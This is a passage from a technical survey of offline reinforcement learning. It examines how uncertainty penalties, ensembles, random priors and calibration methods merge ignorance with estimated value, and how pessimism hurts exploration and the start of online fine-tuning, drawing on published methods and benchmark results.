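The agent also needs the count to recognise estimates that are not based on data. In the version of pessimistic value iteration that Yin and colleagues describe, an untried action gets an estimated reward of zero and an equal chance of leading to every state. Without the count, the agent could mistake these default values for estimates based on data.

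Their penalty is a version of the earlier variance-based one:

$$\Gamma(s,a) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat r + \hat V)}{n(s,a)}} + \frac{H}{n(s,a)}$$

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and the formula omits constants and logarithms. The variance measures aleatoric uncertainty, and 1/n measures epistemic uncertainty. They are separate factors in the formula, but Γ merges them, as this example with H = 10 shows.

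| Outcomes | Trials | Variance | First term | Second term | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 400 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Always the same | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With four times as many trials, Γ would fall to 0.056 for the noisy action and 0.031 for the other, a difference that Γ alone does not show.

The agent estimates the variance from the same trials, so the estimate may miss rare outcomes. If an action has a 1% chance of disaster, 50 trials will contain no disaster about 61% of the time, and the estimated variance may then be zero. The second term guards against this. After 50 trials it is 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 drop in expected reward from a 1% chance of losing all 10 units.

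### Ensembles and random priors

With neural networks, the usual substitute for a count is the disagreement within an ensemble. If N networks differ only in their random starting weights, it is the standard deviation of their estimates:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2}$$

Training makes the networks' value estimates similar for logged actions. For other actions, the estimates depend on the networks' starting weights and on how the architecture generalises, so they often differ. But if the architecture extrapolates in much the same way from any starting point, the estimates will be similar even for actions absent from the data.

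*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compares measures of uncertainty on a small regression task. The training points formed separate clusters, and an ensemble of ten networks showed almost no uncertainty in the gaps between the clusters.

Ensembles also work poorly when the data are too uniform. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) sometimes had to add a CQL-style penalty to their ensemble method when a dataset contained only expert behaviour. They think the networks could not predict the values of bad actions because the data contained none.

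Models can also be right to agree about actions that the data doesn't cover. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five models on a task in which an agent moves along a line in steps of up to 1 unit. The logged steps were optimal ones with a little noise. The models often agreed about steps unlike any in the data, which Wang and colleagues count as a failure to detect unfamiliar actions. They attribute it to the ensemble mixing up aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But the next position is presumably the old one plus the step, and a model can learn that from a narrow range of steps. If so, the models could predict where the unfamiliar steps led and were right to agree.

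One way to keep networks from agreeing by accident is to add a fixed random function to each:

$$Q_i(x) = f_i(x) + g_i(x)$$

Here x is the input, f is a network the agent trains, and g is a fixed random function called a prior. On the data, f learns to cancel g, so the members' outputs agree. Away from the data, training does not make f cancel g exactly, so some of the differences between the random functions remain.

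How much uncertainty remains depends on the choice of g. The standard choice is an untrained neural network. In Diaz-Bone and colleagues' test, the uncertainty between the clusters also disappeared with this choice. They found that such a network was close to a straight line over the whole range. Once f has learned to cancel a straight line at two clusters, it will tend to cancel it between them.

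They instead build g from random cosine waves, so that its values at two inputs have a correlation of about

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the designer chooses the length ℓ. In their test, the uncertainty now grew with distance from the data. In the ideal case, one exact observation leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-k^2}$ of the original uncertainty at another input. If ℓ is 5 mg, observing the cure rate at 10 mg leaves 80% of the uncertainty about 15 mg. If ℓ is 20 mg, it leaves 25%. The agent will be overconfident if ℓ is too large, but at least the assumption about similarity is now a number that the designer can see and change.

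### When ensemble members share a target

An ensemble can also mislead because of how the agent trains it. Ghasemipour and colleagues compare two ways to compute a lower bound equal to the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, and the agent subtracts the standard deviation only when it reads off the bound. With a shared target, every network learns from the same number, which already includes a penalty:

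$$y_i = r + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a') \quad\text{(independent)}, \qquad y = r + \gamma\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \sigma(s',a')\big] \quad\text{(shared)}$$

A shared target removed most of the two networks' disagreement about action D in the earlier example. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that a shared target can also turn the penalty into a bonus.

They derive this for extremely wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description. Let $e_i$ be the part of network i's estimates at the next states that comes from its random starting weights, and let B be the matrix that carries values backwards through the dataset. After many rounds of training, the amounts subtracted from the mean are

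$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B e_i)^2\big]} \quad\text{(independent)}, \qquad B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[e_i^2\big]} \quad\text{(shared)}$$

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. The independent version can't be negative. The shared version can, because B may have negative entries. When a network lowers its estimate for one action, it may raise its estimate for another as a side effect.

For example, suppose the starting weights cause a standard deviation of 0.1 in the estimates for action X and 0.4 in those for action Y, and the row of B for X is (1, −0.5). With a shared target, the penalty on X is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1, so the agent's ignorance about Y raises the supposed lower bound for X to 0.1 above the mean. With independent targets and unrelated errors, the penalty on X is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}$, or about 0.22.

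Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data to check that this can happen outside the theory of wide networks. They discarded runs in which learning might have diverged. In 221 of the rest, the shared target produced a bonus for at least one action. The datasets had only 25 transitions with 60 input dimensions, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice.

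Tests on standard benchmarks suggest that the choice of target matters a great deal in some tasks. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. The table compares CQL and IQL with MSG, a method from Ghasemipour and colleagues that uses independent targets.

| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
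| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Switching to shared targets, a change of two lines of code, made the agent fail these tasks completely with either number of networks, whether the target was the mean minus the standard deviation or the smallest estimate. The strength of pessimism was tuned for each task, and some of the best settings included a CQL-style penalty. The best setting for the large "play" maze did not, so the ensemble's disagreement was the only source of pessimism there.

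The difference was smaller on the D4RL running tasks. With four networks, using the smallest estimate as a shared target worked as well as using independent targets. With 64 networks, the shared target's performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets, while the performance of MSG, which uses independent targets, hardly changed.

Independent targets require separate networks, which multiplies the compute needed for training. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three kinds of ensemble that reduce this compute by sharing most of their weights. These performed about as well as other leading methods on the easier tasks but did worse than the full ensemble in the mazes.

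### Learning reward and uncertainty through separate objectives

Random priors cause a further problem when the agent estimates values with Bellman backups. The trained network f has to make up for the prior at both the current and the next state, so in effect it learns from the reward

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

If the true reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and the prior is 1.2 at the next state and −0.5 at the current one, the network learns as if the reward were 1.58. Later backups spread this noise through the value estimates.

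Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoid this by training separate networks for reward and uncertainty. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, minimises three errors:

$$\begin{aligned} L_b &= \big(r + \gamma\,b(s',a') - b(s,a)\big)^2\\ L_c &= \big(g(s,a) + c(s,a)\big)^2\\ L_w &= \big(\gamma\,\big[\,|g+c| + w\,\big](s',a') - w(s,a)\big)^2 \end{aligned}$$

Network b estimates expected reward without using the prior g. Network c learns to cancel the prior on the data, so |g + c| is small for familiar actions and can stay large for unfamiliar ones. Network w adds up the uncertainty from future steps.

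DEVOTE also separates an action's own uncertainty from that of later steps. If |g + c| equalled the count-based penalties, action D in the earlier example, whose exit has only four trials, would have a |g + c| of 0.01 and a w of 0.45. The agent could then attribute nearly all the uncertainty about D to later steps.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the separation on a task in which a cart swings up a pole. They took data from a half-trained policy and estimated that policy's value both with ordinary backups and with separate objectives. With separate objectives, the uncertainty better identified states unlike the data and tracked the actual errors in value more closely, for every length ℓ they tried. In this comparison, w carried signed residuals rather than absolute ones.

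They switched to absolute residuals because these gave a better signal for exploration, but absolute values cannot cancel, so the result is less suitable as an estimate of error. Without discounting, 100 steps with an uncertainty of 0.05 each add up to 5, although the typical total would be only 0.5 if the errors were independent. |g + c| also depends on the scale of the prior, so it is not a confidence interval.

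DEVOTE also computes the two stored numbers for different policies. The policy for b maximises reward, while the policy for w seeks both reward and uncertainty. An action can therefore have a high w because it gives access to unexplored places that the reward-maximising policy would never enter. To indicate how far b can be trusted, DEVOTE would need to compute w for the same policy as b.

### Calibrating disagreement

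An ensemble's disagreement has no natural scale, so a standard deviation of 0.5 may be large in one task and negligible in another. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) sets the scale with split conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to bound prediction error. If new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the error stays within the bound with a chosen probability.

UNIQ extends IQL. For each state, IQL learns an expectile of the values of the logged actions, a kind of average that can give high values extra weight. At level τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value. UNIQ trains an ensemble of state-value networks and measures how far their mean prediction $\bar V$ misses on each held-out transition:

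$$\alpha_i = \big|\,r_i + \gamma \bar V(s_i') - \bar V(s_i)\,\big|$$

It then takes a high quantile $\hat q$ of these errors, such as the value that 90% of them stay below, and divides the ensemble's disagreement by it:

$$u(s) = \frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q}$$

UNIQ sets τ lower in states where u(s) is larger. If τ can range from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, a poorly covered state gets a value close to that of an average logged action, and a well-covered state gets a value closer to that of the best logged action.

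Dividing by $\hat q$ makes the measure easier to compare across tasks, but it can't correct the ensemble's mistakes within a task. Upadhyay notes that $\hat q$ is one scale for the whole environment and gives no guarantee for individual states. Dividing every σ(s) by the same number leaves the states' ranking unchanged. If the networks wrongly agree about an unfamiliar state, u(s) is near zero whatever $\hat q$ is.

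Noise can also distort the scale, because the errors $\alpha_i$ are large when rewards are random, even if the agent knows the average reward exactly. If noise doubles $\hat q$, then u(s) is halved and the agent becomes less cautious without having learned anything. Because u depends only on the state, it also can't distinguish between two actions in the same state. In the three-action example, it would be the same for B and C, even though the agent knows B well and C hardly at all.

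UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL, and scored higher on all nine, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. EDAC, which uses a much larger ensemble, averaged 92.9. UNIQ's gains over IQL were largest on the hopper and walker2d tasks and very small on halfcheetah.

The evidence that calibration caused the improvement is weaker. In a test with one random seed, removing $\hat q$ reduced the score on the hopper's medium-replay data from 59.3 to 16.1. But in the main results, the full method scored 101.6 on the same data, averaged over three seeds that include this one. If one seed scored 59.3, the other two would have to average about 123, more than any method scored on any of the nine datasets. The scores of 59.3 and 101.6 probably come from different settings or different points in training. If the main results use the best point in training, they may also overstate UNIQ's performance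 relative to IQL.

Calibration did not remove the need to tune caution for each task either. UNIQ also subtracts κσ in its backups, where σ is the uncalibrated disagreement. With κ = 1, it scored 77.4 on one walker2d dataset but 13.7 on the hopper's medium-replay data. With κ = 0, it scored 82.5 and 58.1. Upadhyay therefore chose κ separately for each task, setting it to zero for the hopper's medium-replay data.

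### Sorting unfamiliar actions into helpful and harmful

Two recent methods go beyond measuring ignorance and try to predict which unfamiliar actions are good. Both use the fact that an unfamiliar action may lead to a familiar state. If the agent can predict that state and has learned its value, it can judge the action without having tried it.

Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduce one of them, ADAC. It learns a value V for each state from the logged data, along with a model that predicts the next state. To judge an action, it draws 25 typical actions from a model of the behaviour policy and computes

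$$A(a\mid s) = V(\hat s'_a) - \operatorname{quantile}\big\{V(\hat s'_1),\dots,V(\hat s'_{25})\big\}$$

where $\hat s'_a$ is the predicted next state after action a. The result is positive if the action leads to a better state than most typical actions do, for instance better than 75% of them. ADAC adds a multiple of A to the action's value in each backup, so it rewards some unfamiliar actions and penalises others.

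To test whether this finds good actions outside the data, they recorded 853 successful but roundabout routes through a simple maze. The shortest possible route takes about 142 steps, and every recorded route took at least 175. After training, ADAC often went straight to the goal, while the same method without A mostly followed the three kinds of route in the data. On the AntMaze tasks, adding A raised the average score from 69.6 to 80.6.

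The maze suits this approach because a point moves according to the same rules everywhere outside the walls, so a model can learn from the roundabout routes what a step in a new direction will do. ADAC doesn't check whether the predicted state resembles the states in the data. If V is too high in some state the data never reached, ADAC will reward actions that appear to lead there.

DOSER, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds this check. It trains two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, one on the logged actions and one on the logged states. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it, uses the action model to remove the noise, and measures the error between the result and the original. The error tends to be larger for unfamiliar actions, so DOSER classes an action as unfamiliar if its error is above a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of errors on the logged data.

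With this threshold, the test wrongly flagged 0.9% of a sample of logged actions. It caught 58% of actions that Wang and colleagues had altered with noise of scale 0.5, and 97% at scale 1. It therefore misses many actions that lie just outside the data.

The error mainly measures how rare an action is. On artificial data with a known distribution, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the negative log-probability of each point. Like CQL's penalty, it therefore reflects an action's share of the logged data rather than the number of times the action was tried.

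For an action that it flags as unfamiliar, DOSER predicts the next state $\hat s'_a$. It also draws ten actions from the model of the behaviour policy, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and predicts the state $\hat s'_*$ to which that one leads. The unfamiliar action counts as helpful if

$$E_s(\hat s'_a) \le \tau_s \quad\text{and}\quad V(\hat s'_a) \ge V(\hat s'_*)$$

where $E_s$ is the restoration error for states and $\tau_s$ its threshold. Otherwise the action counts as harmful.

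| Predicted next state | Its value | Label | Training target for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | At least $V(\hat s'_*)$ | Helpful | $0.9\,\big(Q_* + V(\hat s'_a) - V(\hat s'_*)\big)$ |
| Familiar | Below $V(\hat s'_*)$ | Harmful | Lowest possible value |
| Unfamiliar | Any | Harmful | Lowest possible value |

Here $Q_*$ is the estimated value of the best familiar action. The last two rows again merge ignorance with poor value. An action that leads somewhere known to be slightly worse gets the same target (−366 for the halfcheetah) as one that leads somewhere unknown. A drug that brought patients into a healthier condition than any in the records would count as harmful.

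DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine D4RL datasets, slightly above the 93.0 of the best earlier method in the comparison. Separating harmful unfamiliar actions from the rest contributed little to this score. A version that penalised all unfamiliar actions equally averaged 91.6, and one that penalised only the harmful ones, with no bonus for the rest, averaged 92.1. The full method's largest gain over the uniform penalty was on the halfcheetah medium-replay data, where the score rose from 58.8 to 63.0.

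The small effect of the bonus is unsurprising. The factor of 0.9 means that a helpful action's target exceeds a positive $Q_*$ only if the next state's value improves by more than a ninth of $Q_*$. If $Q_*$ is 90 and the next state is better by 5, the target is 85.5, so the agent would still have a reason to prefer the familiar action.

Wang and colleagues also found that actions labelled helpful had higher learned values than those labelled harmful. This doesn't confirm the labels, since training raises the values of the first group and lowers those of the second. Testing the labels would require running a sample of these actions in the simulator and comparing the results.

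### When the sorting would fail

DOSER's theoretical guarantee assumes that the model's predictions are within a fixed error of the truth for every state and action, including those with no data. The data cannot establish this, by the argument from indistinguishable environments. Two environments can produce the same data even though an untried action leads to a good familiar state in one and a bad familiar state in the other. A model trained on that data makes the same predictions for both, so its predictions must be wrong in at least one.

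The assumption is plausible for D4RL's simulated robots, since the same physics applies to familiar and unfamiliar movements. It is riskier where effects change abruptly, as with a drug that becomes toxic above a certain dose. A model trained only on lower doses would probably predict slightly more benefit from a higher one, and DOSER could then label the toxic dose as helpful.

Random outcomes can also mislead both methods. Their models learn to minimise squared error, so they predict something close to an average next state. If an action leads to the left or right side of a room with equal probability, the model predicts the middle, which may be familiar and valuable even though the action never leads there.

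Randomness affects the state values too, because both methods learn V as an expectile over what followed in the log. Suppose every logged action in a state gives a reward of 10 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. The state is worth 1 on average, but its expectile is 5 at τ = 0.9, the level DOSER uses on most datasets, and about 2.1 at τ = 0.7. At τ = 0.9, an action that leads to this state would look better than one that leads to a certain reward of 3. Chen, Yan and Zhao prove that V approaches the value of the best logged behaviour as τ approaches 1 if transitions are deterministic, but can be too high if they are random.

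Both rules compare only the states that follow an action, not its immediate reward, so a painful or expensive treatment can count as helpful if the patient ends up in a slightly better condition. This hardly matters in a maze where the only reward is at the goal. DOSER's model predicts the reward of each action, so Wang and colleagues could include it in the comparison.

Replacing the model with versions from early in its training directly tested the dependence on it. Performance fell on both halfcheetah datasets tested. On one of them, a poorly trained model could make the agent do worse than with no sorting.

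Wang and colleagues also tried to detect bad predictions by training five models and labelling an action harmful whenever the models disagreed too much. This affected fewer than 5% of actions and did not improve performance. They suggest that the original model was already accurate enough, or that five models were too few to reveal its errors. More models would help only if they made different errors, and five models trained on the same low doses could all fail to identify the toxic dose.

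## What happens to exploration when unfamiliar actions are scored as poor?

Predictions about untested actions can be wrong in ways that existing data cannot reveal. An agent that is free to act can collect the missing data by trying those actions, but a penalty for unfamiliarity discourages it from doing so.

### The same uncertainty with opposite signs

Agents that explore often add uncertainty to an action's estimated value, whereas offline methods subtract it. Under upper-confidence-bound selection, the agent always takes the action with the highest upper bound, which is C in the three-action log.

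Suppose C's true mean is 0.40 and further trials succeed at exactly that rate. After about 58 more trials, C's upper bound falls below A's 0.55 and the agent switches to A, having lost about 6 units of reward. If C's true mean is 0.75, the agent stays with C and gains 0.25 per decision. The standard version of the rule uses a width of $\sqrt{2\log t/n}$, where t is the total number of trials. This width grows slowly while an action goes untried, so the agent eventually returns to every action, including a good one that started with an unlucky run.

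R-MAX, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, extends optimism to problems with many states. It counts visits to each state-action pair and treats a pair as unknown until it has enough visits to estimate the reward and the next state. In the agent's model, every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that pays the largest possible reward forever. The agent then follows the best policy in that model. In the discounted version, an unknown pair has the value

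$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 10 when $R_{\max}$ is 1 and γ is 0.9.

R-MAX therefore also uses one score to represent both ignorance and value, but it scores unknown actions high instead of low. A score of 10 could belong to an action known to lead to the maximum reward at every step, or to one the agent has never tried. MOReL does nearly the opposite, sending unknown state-action pairs to a state with the worst possible reward. The ambiguity does less lasting harm in R-MAX because the high score leads the agent to try the pair, and those visits provide an estimate that replaces the score. An agent that acts on MOReL's low score has no reason to visit the pair.

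Optimism can make an agent give up a lot of reward, though. An agent that could get 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 5, would instead walk six steps without reward towards an unknown action, because the action's optimistic value of 10, discounted over six steps, is $10 \times 0.9^6 \approx 5.3$. It would do the same for every other unknown state-action pair within reach, and most of them may turn out to be worthless.

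### Why underestimates last

Suppose a pessimistic agent is free to try any action and always chooses the one with the highest lower bound. It chooses A, whose lower bound rises from 0.45 towards 0.50 with more trials, while C's stays at 0.25. If C's true mean is 0.75, the agent loses an average of 0.25 per decision and never finds out, because it never tries C. If the agent instead overestimates an action, it tries the action and learns that it is worse than estimated.

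A short calculation shows how large the difference between a penalty and a bonus can be. Suppose an agent knows that a familiar option pays 0.50 on average, and a new action pays either 1 or 0. The agent tries the new action four times, then always takes whichever option scores higher, choosing the new action in a tie. The new action's score is its average payoff so far, minus a penalty or plus a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried it. Once the agent drops the new action, it never returns, because trials of the familiar option give it no information about the new one.

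| The agent goes by | Chance of dropping the new action for good if its true rate is 0.60 | If its true rate is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Over 97% | 100% |
| Mean | 53% | 100% |
| Upper bound | About 2% | 100% |

All three agents eventually reject the new action if it is worse than the familiar one. The optimistic agent takes the longest, typically up to about 100 trials, and loses up to 10 units in the process. If the new action is better, the pessimistic agent almost always rejects it and then loses 0.1 on every later decision. The neutral agent also makes this mistake more than half the time, so the problem can occur without pessimism, though pessimism makes it much worse.

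Jerker Denrell and James March described this pattern in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if a bad first impression makes the learner sample less rather than stop, just as a firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another.

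In Denrell's example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first average is +1, the overall average is expected to end at 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first average is −1, it is expected to end at −2/3, because one new sample offsets little of the low start. Across all learners, the overall average is −0.141, and about 59% underestimate the payoff, even though each learner simply averages all its samples. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, so it matters most where sampling is slow.

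Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who take the sample size into account. Their beliefs are correct on average. But when payoffs and priors are normally distributed and good first impressions lead to larger samples, most of these learners still underestimate the true average, while a minority overestimate it enough to balance them out.

Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that even an ideal learner can stop experimenting too soon. He considered a shop that does not know how well a product would sell at each of two prices. Even if the shop experiments exactly as much as is worthwhile, it has a positive probability of settling permanently on the worse price.

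The same thing happens with the new action if the agent starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9. After two failures, it estimates a success rate of 0.25, so it expects another trial to earn 0.25 less than the familiar option. Even if that trial revealed the true rate exactly, the expected gain over all later decisions would be only about 0.14, so the agent stops trying the new action. An action with a true rate of 0.75 fails its first two trials 1 time in 16, so this agent abandons a much better action at least 6% of the time.

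Even sensible exploration therefore leads to some permanent mistakes. Rothschild's shop stops experimenting because it expects further trials to cost more than they would bring in, whereas an agent that chooses actions by lower bounds on their value stops without making that comparison.

### Deep agents that explore too little

Deep reinforcement learning agents usually add random noise to their actions, so they seldom avoid an action completely and are closer to Denrell's learners, who sample less of what looks bad. In many of these agents, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and others, the critics, estimate their values. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) studied SAC and TD3, which train the actor to choose actions where the smaller of two critics' estimates is high. They point out that the mean of the two estimates plus σ, half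 the gap between them, equals the larger estimate, so the same two critics supply an upper bound as well as a lower one.

SAC's actor draws its actions from a bell curve around its preferred action. Training moves the curve towards the peak of the lower bound and narrows it there. If the peak exists only because the critics have too little data elsewhere, the agent would have to sample far from it to find out, which the narrower curve makes less likely. Ciosek and colleagues call this pessimistic underexploration. Their direct evidence is limited. They plotted the lower bound and the actor's curve for six random states from training on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and saw the pattern in one.

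They also point out that drawing actions from a bell curve wastes samples. The curve is symmetric, so the agent tries both sides of its current preference equally often, although it has usually just come from one side and knows that side well.

Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic, uses a second policy to collect data. It has the same spread as the actor's, but a different centre:

$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\Sigma\,\nabla_a \hat Q_{UB}}{\lVert \nabla_a \hat Q_{UB}\rVert_{\Sigma}}, \qquad \hat Q_{UB} = \bar Q + \beta\sigma$$

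Here $\mu_T$ is the actor's preferred action, Σ describes its spread, and δ limits how far the exploring policy may differ from the actor's policy. With one action dimension, the exploring policy's centre moves $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations from $\mu_T$ in the direction that raises the upper bound. The agent still trains its actor and critics on lower bounds. In one set of tuned settings, it adds 4.66σ to its value estimate when choosing where to explore and subtracts 3.65σ when training the actor.

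On Humanoid, the hardest simulated robot in the tests, Optimistic Actor-Critic reached an average return of 5,033, compared with 4,586 for SAC. It did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and equally well on Walker, and the results on HalfCheetah were too noisy to compare. When Ciosek and colleagues used the lower bound instead of the upper bound to shift the policy, performance fell on Humanoid and changed little elsewhere. Optimism therefore helped clearly in only one task. A better uncertainty estimate might have helped more, since both critics learn from the same target, which removes much of their disagreement.

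An alternative is to change the sign of the uncertainty term during training. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lowers the weight on the actor's uncertainty penalty early on and lets it return to normal as training continues. If the usual weight is 0.5 and the initial reduction is 1, the weight starts at -0.5, which turns the penalty into a bonus of half the uncertainty. For tasks with safety costs, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the exploring policy an upper bound on reward and a lower bound on cost, so it is optimistic about both.

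DEVOTE, the method of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, also uses its separate reward and uncertainty networks to train two separate actors. One actor seeks both reward and uncertainty and collects all the data. But the reward critic learns the value of the other actor's behaviour, because the exploring actor's detours would distort the value estimates.

The bonus disappears wherever the agent has been, so the exploring actor has to keep learning new goals. This is difficult because neural networks can gradually lose the ability to adapt. In a U-shaped maze, more and more of the network's units became inactive and exploration stalled. Diaz-Bone and colleagues fixed this by regularly mixing fresh random parameters into the exploring actor and the network that adds up future uncertainty. This doesn't damage what the agent has learned about reward, because that is stored in a different network.

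DEVOTE visited more of the state space than the other methods in two of three reward-free tasks and matched the best of them in the third. It also collected the most reward in two robot tasks where an easy partial reward can lead the agent to stop before it finds the real goal.

### The drop at the start of online learning

Many practitioners train an agent on a fixed dataset and then fine-tune it by letting it act and continue learning. Its performance often collapses when fine-tuning begins. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, trace this to conservative values far below the returns any real policy would earn.

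Suppose the agent's preferred action in some state is worth 0.80, but conservative training has scored it at 0.20. During fine-tuning, the agent tries another action worth 0.40 and learns its true value. That action now looks twice as good as the preferred one, so the agent switches to it and gets half the reward. The reward recovers only once the agent corrects the original action's value. In a robot pick-and-place task, CQL's success rate fell when fine-tuning began and recovered while its values rose to a realistic level.

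Cal-QL prevents values from falling too far by setting a floor. It uses a reference policy μ, normally the behaviour policy, and aims for

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] \ge V^{\mu}(s)$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is what the reference policy earns from state s onward. The agent can often estimate this by adding up the rewards that followed in the log. In the part of CQL's objective that pushes values down, Cal-QL replaces $Q(s,a)$ with

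$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)$$

so the push stops once the value falls below the floor. If the behaviour policy earned 0.50 in the example, the preferred action would score at least about 0.50, and an action worth 0.40 could no longer displace it. An action worth 0.60 still could. The floor protects only against actions that are worse than the reference policy.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robotic hand. The table shows regret averaged over fine-tuning, where 1 is the worst possible.

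| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC without conservatism | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| O3F, which explores optimistically | 44 | 45 | 0.54 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Simply removing the conservatism at the start of fine-tuning made the agent worse. Optimistic exploration with O3F gave uneven results. It reached 97 and 99 in the two medium mazes, but its score in one of the large mazes fell from 68 to 1.

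The floor helps most with narrow datasets. On a maze dataset with only one start and one goal, CQL's values were much too low. Its performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. On a more varied dataset for the same maze, CQL's values were already above the floor, and the two methods performed similarly.

Nakamoto and colleagues also split the loss at each stage of fine-tuning into two parts:

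$$V^{*} - V^{\pi} = \big[V^{*} - \max_a Q\big] + \big[\max_a Q - V^{\pi}\big]$$

If the best policy is worth 0.90, the agent's policy is worth 0.80 and its highest estimate is 0.20, the parts are 0.70 and −0.60, which add up to a loss of 0.10. The identity also shows why optimism suits agents that can explore. If the highest estimate is at least $V^{*}$, the loss is no larger than the agent's overestimate of its own policy, and acting on that policy produces the data to correct the overestimate. If the highest estimate is below $V^{\pi}$, the loss is limited only by how far the agent underestimates the best policy, and data on the agent's own policy may never correct that underestimate.

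Cal-QL changes the scale of the score but still combines estimated value and unfamiliarity in one number. After training, an unfamiliar action may score near the behaviour policy's average instead of far below it. The agent still can't tell from that score whether the action is well tested and average or one it knows nothing about.

### Fine-tuning without the old data

In these experiments, Cal-QL kept training on the offline dataset during fine-tuning. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested fine-tuning without that data. In a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and stayed there. Cal-QL's success rate also fell and later recovered, but it barely rose above its starting level.

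They attribute this to a "downward spiral" in the values. During its first online steps, the agent reaches states slightly outside the old data. Conservative training has given low values to the actions there, and the Bellman backup passes those low values to the actions that led to those states. If a good action worth 0.80 leads to a state scored at 0.10, its new target is 0.09, assuming γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward. CQL and Cal-QL also keep lowering the values of actions missing from the new data, and at first almost all actions are missing.

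WSRL makes two changes. The agent first takes 5,000 steps with its offline policy frozen, to collect data on its normal behaviour before it updates anything. It then continues with an ordinary online algorithm, SAC, without CQL's conservative term, though it still uses ten critics to guard against overestimation. Without the 5,000 steps, learning was slower or less reliable in all three environments tested. Learning was also much slower when the agent continued with Cal-QL instead of SAC.

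On a peg-insertion task with a real robot arm, WSRL raised the success rate from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which went to the frozen steps. A method that learned from scratch with access to the same offline data had no successes after 50 minutes. In simulation, WSRL's performance still drops at the start of fine-tuning but recovers quickly.

WSRL does not separate uncertainty from value either. It replaces the merged values with better ones where the agent is already active. Elsewhere, the old low values remain until the agent happens to go there, and the agent cannot tell which are low only because data were missing.

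### Reshaping the values

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, offer a different explanation for the drop. They trained agents offline, fine-tuned them with SAC, and measured the reward of networks whose parameters lay on a straight line between the two results. In the kitchen and door-opening tasks, the reward fell along this line for every earlier method they tested, and the same methods dropped at the start of fine-tuning. On a hopper dataset, three of the four methods improved steadily along the line, and those three also transferred without a drop. They conclude that offline training often ends on a hill separated by a valley from the one that SAC climbs.

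De Lara and Shkurti enlarged the dataset in two environments until it was sufficient for learning an optimal policy, but fine-tuning still quickly undid what the agents had learned. This suggests that lack of data is not the whole cause of the drop. Their evidence for the valleys is a correlation, though, and training does not have to follow a straight line.

SMAC changes the slope of the value function. During offline training, it adds a term that encourages

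$$\nabla_a Q(s,a) \approx \alpha(s)\,\nabla_a \log \pi^{\mathcal D}(a\mid s)$$

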